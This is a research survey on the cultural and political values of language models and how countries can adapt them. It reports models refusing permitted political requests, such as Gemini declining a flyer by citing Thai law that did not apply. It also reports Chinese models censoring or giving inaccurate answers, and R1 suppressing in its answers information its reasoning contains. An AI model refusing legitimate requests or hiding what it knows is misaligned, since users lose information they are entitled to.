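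When the question named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. The average country is 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so a model that always gave the world-average answer would have done better. Naming the country cut the error to between 0.15 and 0.24. The models can evidently reproduce much of how Iranians answer these questions, but their default answers are different. Even with the country named, three of the four models placed societies too far towards self-expression, and the Chinese model, Qwen, overshot the most. Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were among the five countries placed least accurately.

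Daryani and colleagues asked models how "a population of adults" would answer, so their result shows how a model describes people in general. The model's own advice could differ.

In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) asked ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek about the values and opinions covered by the European Social Survey. They asked each question 20 times in English, took the most common answer and compared it with the answers of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Swedes matched the models best and Bulgarians worst, with a gap of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scandinavians and central Europeans generally matched well, while people in some Balkan and Baltic countries matched poorly. The pattern was similar across the models, so using a European developer's model would not necessarily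 give Bulgarians a closer match.

Scores varied more between models than between countries, with model averages ranging from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude's higher score does not necessarily make it the better match, because the two highest scorers, Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, both tend to answer in the middle of the scale, where an answer is never very far from anyone's.

A third comparison, *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026), covers twelve American, French, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese models, most of them small. Two refused too many questions for the researchers to place them on the cultural map. The other ten, including Chinese models from the Qwen and Yi families, all landed in the map's self-expression half.

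Earlier studies found the same lean. The model Durmus and colleagues studied was most similar to people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared five OpenAI models, released between 2020 and 2024, with 107 countries and territories. On their version of the map, GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The three nearest countries were Finland, Andorra and the Netherlands, so the "West Coast American bias" that Leslie Teo complained of at SEA-LION's launch looks more northern European than American.

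### Chinese models and Chinese law

Article 4 of China's 2023 rules for generative AI requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability. Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. Article 21 applies penalties from existing laws to violations. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to the research institute CEIAS. Regulators also audit compliance, focusing on how models answer politically sensitive questions.

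In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in 100 separate conversations each. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate in about 22 per cent of cases, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

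The law is the most likely cause, although Pan and Xu say that their data cannot prove it. The language of the question mattered much less than the developer's location. If the Chinese models had simply learned from censored text, language should have mattered a great deal. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the Chinese models, predates the rules, which took effect in August 2023.

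*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates political censorship from general caution by giving models political requests that were identical except for their setting in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. They were also more sensitive to whether a request would help people act together than to whether it criticised the government, and refused more often to help organise even peaceful pro-government rallies. Research on social-media censorship in China has long shown the same priority. A user in Nairobi asking for help with a local march would probably be refused less often than one asking about a march in Beijing.

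Chinese models vary a lot, however. In *R1dacted* (2025), Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts. The US standards agency NIST found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. In an earlier NIST evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. NIST belongs to a government that competes with China over AI, but Pan and Xu's independent results are consistent with its findings. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that models other developers derive from Chinese ones do not always keep the censorship.

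### American and European models on politics

American companies have no comparable duty to protect their government from criticism, yet their models also refuse to criticise some governments more often than others. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models from five American companies and DeepSeek to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, the models refused 34 per cent of requests about countries that restrict political speech and 14 per cent of requests about countries that permit it. Fortune (2026) lists the restrictive group as China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand, Turkey and Cambodia.

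Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the Board sent its requests from Australia, where Thai law does not apply. Other models responded that they had a general policy against criticising named leaders, but criticised Donald Trump without mentioning that policy. The Board used only seven prompts and could not establish the cause. The models may have learned the restrictions from their training text, or their developers may have made them cautious about putting users at risk. In either case, a Thai dissident who uses an American model to escape her government's censorship may still encounter some of the same restrictions.

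Evidence on European models is thinner. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models with questions about political figures and found that Mistral refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. Russia's GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian. Some refusals reflected a lack of knowledge rather than avoidance, since the researchers also counted cases where a model said it did not know the person.

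### Can a survey measure a model's values?

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that many of these findings reflect the test more than the model. They asked five leading models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries on the same questions, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. If reversing the options can move a model's answers that far, its position relative to Brazil or France means little.

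Khan and colleagues' best example concerns an earlier finding that GPT-4o valued human lives differently depending on nationality. In the original study, the model had to choose between two options. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Nguyen and Ahmad reached a similar conclusion by comparing the noise in each model's answers, from random variation and rewording, with the differences between models. The noise was larger in 42 per cent of the cases they could measure. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one small Mistral model by 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries.

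A model's answers also depend on how a question is framed. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey, framed in several ways. Telling GPT-5.4 that its user came from a particular country moved its answers only 0.007 closer to those of people in that country, on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking it to predict how someone from that country would answer moved them 0.073 closer. Translating the question without naming a country moved three of the four models' answers slightly further from those of people who speak that language. A model's fluency in Arabic, for example, is therefore not evidence that it shares its Arab users' values.

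These objections rule out rankings of which country a model most resembles. They weaken the general finding less, because models lean towards secular or self-expressive countries across different surveys, wordings and model generations. Random noise would scatter the models over the map, but Nguyen and Ahmad, who criticise the method, found all ten models on the same side.

Researchers can also make the test more stable. Daryani and colleagues had each model estimate what percentage of people would choose each answer, and averaged ten attempts. They cite another study in which such estimates barely changed with rewording (correlations were above 0.96). However, this method measures a model's estimates of people's answers, not how the model treats people.

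Instead of using questionnaires, other researchers have studied what models write when they aren't asked for their opinion. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model how favourable the writer of each description seemed towards the person described. They found that the models differed mainly along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Models from Western countries rated advocates of equality, minorities and human rights more favourably. The Arabic-oriented models Jais and Silma were at the nationalist end. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese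 models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave more favourable ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

This is better evidence for the second premise than most of the surveys provide, because users really do ask chatbots to describe politicians. It also shows more difference between developers' home regions than the surveys do. One weakness is that each model graded its own work, and models may differ in what they count as favourable. The models also date from 2024. Still, Waight and colleagues confirmed their own finding about Chinese and English using questions from real users.

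Indirect tests can be unstable too. Khan and colleagues had models choose between job applicants' cover letters that had been rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Preferences shifted when the model had to explain its reasoning before choosing. For some values, they also shifted when the model was asked to act as a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

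### Which citizens count as the country?

Even a perfect measurement would not settle whose answers a model should match. Suppose one country splits 60/40 in favour of a proposal and its neighbour splits 60/40 against it. Two people chosen at random will disagree 48 per cent of the time if they come from the same country and 52 per cent of the time if they come from different ones. The difference is only four percentage points, even though the majorities are opposed.

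A model that always sides with the majority may agree with very few people on everything. If a country splits 60/40 on ten unrelated questions, fewer than one citizen in a hundred will agree with the majority on all ten. Real opinions are related, so the true share would be higher, but the average citizen would still disagree with the model on four questions out of ten. Averaging the answers can be worse, because if half the population strongly supports abortion rights and half strongly opposes them, a model that takes the middle position represents nobody.

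Social scientists disagree about how much nations matter to people's values. As Wightman and colleagues describe, Fischer and Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Akaliyski and colleagues defend nations as powerful cultural units. Wightman and colleagues' results partly support both sides. A person's country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in how well a model matched that person, at least as much as 15 social characteristics combined, including education, income and religion. Adjusting for differences in social make-up hardly reduced the gaps between countries.

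But country and social characteristics together never explained more than 43 per cent of the variation, so most of it was among people from the same country with similar social characteristics. For most models, country also mattered much less when the questions were about personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition or adventure, than when they were about opinions on public issues.

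Within Europe, the models matched richer and better-educated people more closely than others. The gap in match between people who live comfortably on their income and those who find it very difficult to live on theirs was 0.04, a little under half the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. Muslims had the worst match of any social group in the study. A national model that copied the average Swede's values would not help a poor Muslim in Malmö, and might fit her worse than a foreign model that adjusted to her. Who chooses a national model's values therefore matters a great deal.

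*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) analyses World Values Survey respondents and finds five types of people that recur across countries in different proportions. The largest type, 37 per cent of respondents, values novelty and independence. Another 24 per cent are "quiet conformists", who score low on every value in the survey. If this is right, a model that could adjust to a few such types might suit more people than a separate version for each country.

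Treating a country as having a single set of values can also caricature its citizens. Durmus and colleagues asked their model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. The model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74 per cent, although only about 31 per cent of Russians chose that answer, roughly the same share as in the United States. It gave "morally acceptable" a probability of 0.5 per cent, though 42 per cent of Russians chose it.

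## Can people adapt a foreign model to their own values?

People can bring a foreign model's answers much closer to their country's average answers, sometimes with a single sentence of instructions. The third premise, that users cannot adapt foreign models enough, is therefore too strong as a general claim. It is more plausible for questions that need local knowledge or a small language, and for institutions that rely on closed models. These institutions can use only the methods their supplier allows, and OpenAI is withdrawing one of the most useful.

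The methods run roughly from cheapest to dearest, although steering takes little computing once someone has the weights.

| Method | What changes | What it needs | Does it work on closed models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's instructions | The text the model reads in one conversation | A sentence or two | Yes |
| An operator's standing instructions | The text the model reads before every conversation | A page of guidance, and ideally survey data to test it against | Yes |
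| Fine-tuning on local examples | The weights | Hundreds or thousands of good answers | If the supplier offers it |
| Preference training | The weights | Thousands of answers that local people have compared | If the supplier offers it |
| Steering | The model's internal signals while it answers | A few hundred pairs of contrasting texts | Generally no |
| Continued pre-training | The weights | Billions of words of local text | Generally no |

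### Instructions

A user can tell the model that she lives in Jordan and wants answers that suit a Jordanian family. An operator (the company or institution that builds a service on a model) can put standing instructions before every conversation. Jordan's education ministry, for example, could describe its curriculum and customs once so that pupils don't have to explain them each time.

The wording of the prompt matters a great deal. In the test by Wedgwood and colleagues, asking the model to predict how people in a country would answer worked far better than telling it the user's country.

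Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, tested whether instructions could bring five open-weight models' answers closer to each country's survey results. They asked each model the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map and measured its distance from each country on the map. They then repeated the test with the instruction "You are a citizen of [country]", and again with instructions found by a software search. In the most successful version of the search, a large model generated instructions and the software kept the one that brought answers closest to the survey results. They tuned the instruction on four-fifths of the countries and scored it on the rest. The table gives the average distance in map units, so lower is better.

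| Model | No country named | "You are a citizen of…" | Optimised instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

Naming the country cut the distance between a model's answers and that country's by between 29 and 56 per cent. The optimised instruction cut it by more for every model except Llama 3.3. Countries whose answers were far from a model's defaults gained most. With the larger GPT-OSS model, the optimised instruction brought answers 4.29 units closer to Jordan's but only 0.14 units closer to those of the United States, which were already much closer to the model's defaults.

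These averages hide some failures. Eren and colleagues found that some instructions improved the average but worsened the match for particular countries or regions. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), which tested eight models on six countries, similarly reports that naming the country reduced the total distance for seven models, but that they did significantly worse than expected on France. Claude Opus 4 and the French model Mistral Large did not come very close to any of the six countries.

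Instructions may also work less well in the user's own language. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) compared models with Americans and Chinese people. Naming the country in English reduced the total distance between models and people by 18.7 per cent, compared with only 4.9 per cent in Simplified Chinese. An operator could perhaps write its standing instructions in English and let users write in Chinese, but a user who knows no English couldn't write such instructions herself.

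A more basic problem with this evidence is that it mostly measures impersonation. A Jordanian pupil who asks whether to report a friend for cheating wants good advice, and an imitation of the average Jordanian adult may not provide it. Eren and colleagues acknowledge that a closer match on ten survey questions does not guarantee suitable behaviour in a long conversation.

### Fine-tuning on local examples

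To fine-tune the model, the ministry could ask teachers to write a few thousand sample replies in the style they want the tutor to use, and train the model on them. The model would then answer that way in every conversation without any instructions.

Opinion surveys work badly on their own as training data, though they are convenient because they already record what a population thinks. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) reports that training on World Values Survey answers alone was ineffective at adapting values and made the models lose some factual knowledge. Adding descriptive text about each culture helped them keep both their facts and the differences between cultures. This is fairly intuitive, because a model can't learn how religion enters into a wedding or a business dispute from a reply of "7 out of 10" on the importance of religion.

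Survey training can also make a model's answers too uniform. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) found that this training erases variation between cultures, and *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), which used survey data from 14 countries, describes a trade-off between matching a culture and keeping answers diverse. One partial remedy is to have the model output the distribution of a population's answers and then draw answers from it. When *The Limits of Simulated Societies* tried this with GPT-4o, it restored variety on one question but lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points.

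### Preference training

People find it easier to choose between two answers than to write a perfect one. Developers have long used such choices in post-training, usually by first training a separate model to predict them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip that step and train on the choices directly. Their method minimises this loss:

L(θ) = −E [ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

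- x is the prompt, y_w is the answer that raters preferred and y_l is the answer they rejected.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives answer y. The base model stays fixed as a reference.
- π_θ(y | x) is the same probability for the model in training, whose weights are θ. Dividing it by π_ref gives the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability.
- β controls how closely the new model keeps to the base model. A higher β keeps it closer.
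- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, the probability the model implicitly assigns to raters preferring y_w.
- E means the average over all the pairs in the data, and log is the natural logarithm.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a pair of replies that populations might rank differently. A user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One reply hopes that the user's faith will bring strength, and the other gives secular reassurance that healing takes time. Suppose local raters prefer the religious reply, but the base model gives it a probability of 1 per cent and the secular one 10 per cent. (Real replies of any length are far less probable, but only the ratios matter.) Let β be 0.1.

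Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and their logarithms are 0. σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Training raises the probability of the religious reply and lowers that of the secular one. Once the religious reply has quadrupled to 4 per cent and the secular one has fallen to a quarter of its old level, 2.5 per cent, the calculation is:

0.1 × log 4 − 0.1 × log ¼ = 0.277

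σ(0.277) is 0.569, and the loss is down to 0.564. The religious reply, which was a tenth as likely as the secular one, is now more likely.

The method gives more weight to pairs that the model still gets wrong. This pair's weight is 1 minus the σ value, so it has fallen from 0.5 to 0.431. If β were 0.5, the same change in probabilities would have cut the weight to 0.2, so training would slow down sooner and leave the model closer to its base.

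The loss depends only on how far the probabilities have moved from the base model's. If the base model had given the religious reply one time in a million, the same fourfold changes would have lowered the loss just as much, but almost no user would have seen that reply.

### Whose preferences are available?

Raters can choose only among the answers they see, which is a serious limit. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies written to express different values. The researchers also collected replies from 21 models, and the English ones were almost all secular and self-expressive. They matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

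When the researchers drew four replies from a model in the usual way, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included one with traditional values, so a rater who wanted such a reply usually had no way to express that preference. When they told a model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values, the share rose to 60 per cent.

They then trained two Llama models to favour particular values. Models trained on ordinary sets of replies beat the originals about as often as chance, while those trained on the more varied sets won around 70 to 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn these preferences from suitable data, but not that people would like the results better.

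The older dataset in that comparison, PRISM, records how 1,500 English-speaking people from many countries rated models' replies. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that only the samples from Britain and the United States were recruited to be census-representative. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons, 99 per cent of them in English. Zhang and colleagues used the more varied replies to build Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries as their survey. About two-thirds of these comparisons are in languages other than English.

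Newer projects add countries or put the data to use:

- *PLURAL* (2026) criticises PRISM as heavily Western and provides about 18,000 rows of data each for India and Brazil.
- *PALMs* (2026) trained a separate model for each country in Community Alignment, using between 92,348 pairs (France) and 192,696 (India). The researchers translated everything into English first, which isolates values from language but leaves the language problem for later.
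- *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) covers all 22 members of the Arab League, with checks by human annotators. Its Arabic is the formal standard language, which differs from the dialects people speak at home.
- The French government runs a public tool that collects people's prompts and preferences in French. *compar:IA* (2026) describes plans to add other European languages, with a target of tens of thousands of prompts and votes for each.

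Outside the Arab world, a small country will probably find little here that represents its own people. Collecting its own data is affordable, though. Zhang and colleagues' annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour. At those rates and 20 comparisons an hour, 50,000 comparisons would cost the ministry between $70,000 and $225,000. That is at most 3 per cent of the $7.5 million a year that its tutor might cost through a foreign API. Choosing whom to recruit is harder, because the tutor will take on the raters' values.

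### Steering a model from the inside

Each layer of a language model represents the text it is reading as a long list of numbers, called activations. Steering changes these numbers while the model answers, without changing the weights. People generally still need access to the weights to do this, because an API doesn't give customers access to the activations.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, used everyday dilemmas, such as whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They recorded a model's activations for the traditional choice and for the secular choice, subtracted one from the other and averaged the differences over many dilemmas. The result, v, is a direction from traditional to secular. While the model answers new questions, they add a multiple of it to the activations h:

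h′ = h + αv

A positive α makes the answers more secular and a negative one makes them more traditional. Beyond an α of about 0.5 or 0.6, the answers stopped changing.

Dang and colleagues tried to adapt three small open models to the values of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. Steering combined with a description of the country brought the models closer to the survey results than either method alone. The improvement was statistically significant for every pairing of model and country except Gemma and Denmark.

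The main difficulty was that the two axes of the cultural map moved together. For every unit of movement along the intended axis, steering alone moved the models 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other. Making a model more secular therefore also made it more self-expressive. The two traits are correlated among real countries too (r = 0.47), so the models may have learned a real pattern. But a country that is secular and still puts security first would be hard to match this way.

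Steering also made the models somewhat worse at other tasks. In the worst case, Gemma, the easiest to steer, fell from 60.8 to 53.0 per cent on a general knowledge test, while Qwen lost at most about three points.

Better ways of finding the direction may help. *YaPO* (2026) learns the direction through training instead of averaging, and tests it in fifteen cultural settings, some of which share a language. The paper reports consistent gains on questions that only hint at the user's culture, where models usually struggle.

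### Continued pre-training and its cost

Of all these methods, continued pre-training on local text has the best chance of teaching the model a neglected language.

As a standard rule of thumb, training a model takes about 6 × weights × tokens operations. For each weight, reading one token takes roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more. The table applies this rule to a model with 70 billion weights and assumes each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second.

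| Training | Tokens | Operations | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.4 million |
| Continued pre-training | 50 billion | 2.1 × 10²² | 15,000 |
| Preference training on 50,000 pairs of 1,000 tokens | 50 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁹ | 15 |
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens | 5 million | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 |

Continued pre-training on this scale takes one three-hundredth of the computing needed to train a model from scratch. At $3 per chip-hour, it would cost about $44,000 instead of $13 million. Preference training would cost under $100, even after adding about a third to the figure in the table for running the base model for comparison. The raters would cost the ministry roughly a thousand times as much as the chips.

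Real projects cost more than these estimates, because developers repeat runs, test different data mixtures and pay staff. SEA-LION used 76,000 GPU hours and Apertus used 6 million, both above the estimates. Even so, computing is a modest obstacle to adapting a model.

A shortage of text can be a bigger obstacle than a shortage of chips, and more chips won't fix it. Fifty billion tokens is roughly 400,000 English books, and many languages have far less than that in digital form.

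Much less text may be enough to change a model's political slant. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, a few thousand state-scripted articles changed Llama 2's. A ministry that trains a model on whatever local text it can find could therefore accidentally train it to repeat the government's views.

### What closed developers allow

Customers of closed models can always write instructions, but they can train the model further only if the supplier allows it, as Google still does. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* explains how to tune a recent model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Customers can set β themselves, but the tuned model stays on Google's computers.

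OpenAI is closing its equivalent fine-tuning service. Organisations that had never fine-tuned an OpenAI model have been unable to start since 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to train new versions from 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Fine-tuned models will keep running only until the company retires the base models they were built on. Customers who had adapted GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from April 2025, lost their versions in October 2026. A ministry that lost its model this way would still have its training data, but it would have to find another supplier or switch to an open-weight model.

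While the service lasts, OpenAI also decides which adapted models are acceptable. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* explains that the company tests every tuned model in 13 categories and blocks those that fail too often. Most categories concern obvious harms such as violence and self-harm, but one, "propaganda", covers praise for ideologies that violate OpenAI's policies. A government might well disagree with the company about what belongs in that category.

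Governments can also ask OpenAI for a localised version. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) argues that most countries need to adapt the best available AI rather than build their own, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view because it sells such a service. In Estonia, OpenAI has been piloting a version of ChatGPT for students that follows local curricula and teaching methods, which is close to what the ministry wants.

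Some of OpenAI's rules stay the same in every country. The company says it will not let its models enable mass surveillance, persecution or terrorism, or let anyone use them to manipulate people or erode participation in civic life. In its consumer products, localisation may affect language or tone but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires ChatGPT to omit information, OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will tell the user in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why.

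Some requests are hard to place on one side of that line. Calling a body of water the "East Sea" might count as a matter of language, but the Japanese government probably sees it as a matter of substance. The rule seems to leave even less room for a country that wants its history taught with a different emphasis.

The United Arab Emirates will be a harder test than Estonia. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an AI conglomerate chaired by the president's brother, on a version for the UAE government. The article's sources expected it to be fluent in the local dialect and perhaps to restrict some content. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI planned to keep offering the global version there. OpenAI's promise about the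 balance of facts covers consumer products, so it may not apply to a tool that a government commissions for its own use.

The relationship has since grown. In November 2026, Abu Dhabi signed agreements with OpenAI on government services and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026).

Few countries have the UAE's bargaining power. An Abu Dhabi investment company backed by G42 had bought shares in OpenAI a few months before Albergotti's report. OpenAI aimed for only ten national or regional projects in the first phase of its programme for governments. As OpenAI closes self-service fine-tuning, anyone who wants to adapt its models with more than instructions increasingly has to negotiate a deal. A wealthy government can get one much more easily than a school district or a religious minority.

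### What adaptation leaves behind

Changing a model's attitudes does not teach it local facts. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) tried to draw out cultural knowledge by steering models towards the relevant language. The largest gain for any region was 1.5 percentage points, and some settings made the answers worse. The ministry can put facts such as exam dates into the tutor's standing instructions, but a model trained on almost no text about the country's literature will still teach that literature badly.

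A model can stay weak in a language for similar reasons. Albergotti's source at OpenAI said that the company adapts its models to dialects by making better use of samples already in the pre-training data. This should work well for Emirati Arabic, which has at least some presence online. If the original developer barely included a language, there are few samples to use, which is why SEA-LION's team turned to continued pre-training.

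The base model's political training may also survive adaptation. The best-studied case is R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some of its censorship comes from filters on DeepSeek's servers, which interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive topics in the company's own app. These filters don't apply to people who run the downloaded model, but the model itself still tends to refuse or evade, and changing that takes training.

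Independent groups have fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to questions it had previously suppressed, and the resulting models refused fewer political questions while keeping their ability to reason, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). The paper concludes that R1's censorship is not permanent, but that removing it does not reveal a neutral model underneath.

Retraining works partly because R1 evidently already has much of the information it censors, so retraining does not have to supply it. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the reasoning with the answers on the 99 topics that R1 censored most often. In nearly all cases, the reasoning mentioned many more of the relevant terms than the answer did.

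The second finding concerns DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. *R1dacted* tested V3 on the 10,030 prompts collected because R1 tended to censor them. V3 censored about 13 per cent of them, a much lower rate than R1's. Closely related models can therefore differ widely in how much they censor, as one would expect if much of the censorship comes from the later stages of training.

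A retrained model may refuse fewer questions and still keep its political slant. It may answer a question about Tibet, for example, but draw on the state-scripted articles that are common in Chinese training text. American models are trained on some of the same articles, so switching to one would not fully solve the problem. If the ministry builds its history tutor on R1, it needs to check what the tutor's answers leave out as well as which questions the tutor refuses.

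## How much access do open-weight models provide?

Anyone with suitable machines can run an open-weight model, change it and keep it for good. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. But users must supply the machines and staff themselves, and they have no guarantee of a next version. New versions come from a few companies, and in 2026 officials in both China and the United States considered restricting these releases.

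### What the download includes

If the education ministry downloads a model for its tutor, it can keep pupils' questions on its own machines and use any adaptation method. It also can't lose the tutor the way some OpenAI customers lost their fine-tuned models, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

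Open-weight releases usually leave out the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data description required by the standard definition of open source. The ministry therefore can't check what a model's training data contained about its country's history, and it couldn't rebuild the model without material it wanted to exclude. Switzerland's Apertus is an exception, since its developers released the data and training code along with the weights.

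A downloaded model also doesn't update itself, so someone has to retrain it to cover a new curriculum. Moving to a stronger model means repeating the adaptation and the safety tests. A ministry that runs its own model needs engineers for this work, much of which an API customer pays the supplier to do.

Many users rely on a host instead of running their own machines. A host is a company that runs open-weight models on its own computers and sells access through an API. Hosting is a large business. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reports that one host processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. The ministry would give up some privacy by using a host, but if that host raised prices or closed, another could offer exactly the same model. Contracts with two suppliers of closed models wouldn't give the ministry the same protection, because the second supplier's model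 would behave differently and the ministry would have to repeat its adaptation work.

### How far behind are open models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score on an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

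Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so anyone can now download a model that scores higher on this index than Fable 5, which the US government's June order took offline.

Other measurements mostly give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI lists several of its studies in *Open-weight models*, including Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mozilla estimated the lag from data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

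| Measurement | Date | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, best open model | December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Raschka, best American open model | December 2026 | General | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Completing long tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
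| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |

Some of the variation is real, because open models are closer to the frontier in some skills than in others. Barry's top open model for hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The measured lag also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and this probably raises open models' scores more than closed models' scores. If so, the shorter lags in the table somewhat understate how far behind open models are.

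The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average over the first part of 2026, so it smooths out these changes.

A single model's lag is uncertain. Epoch AI gave Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6 on its own index, with a plausible range of 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5, released more than eight months before K2.6, scored 150.0, and GPT-5.5, released three days after K2.6, scored 158.2. On those figures alone, K2.6 could have been more than eight months behind or not behind at all. Some of the error probably affects every model's score in the same direction, which would make the gaps between models more certain than the scores themselves.

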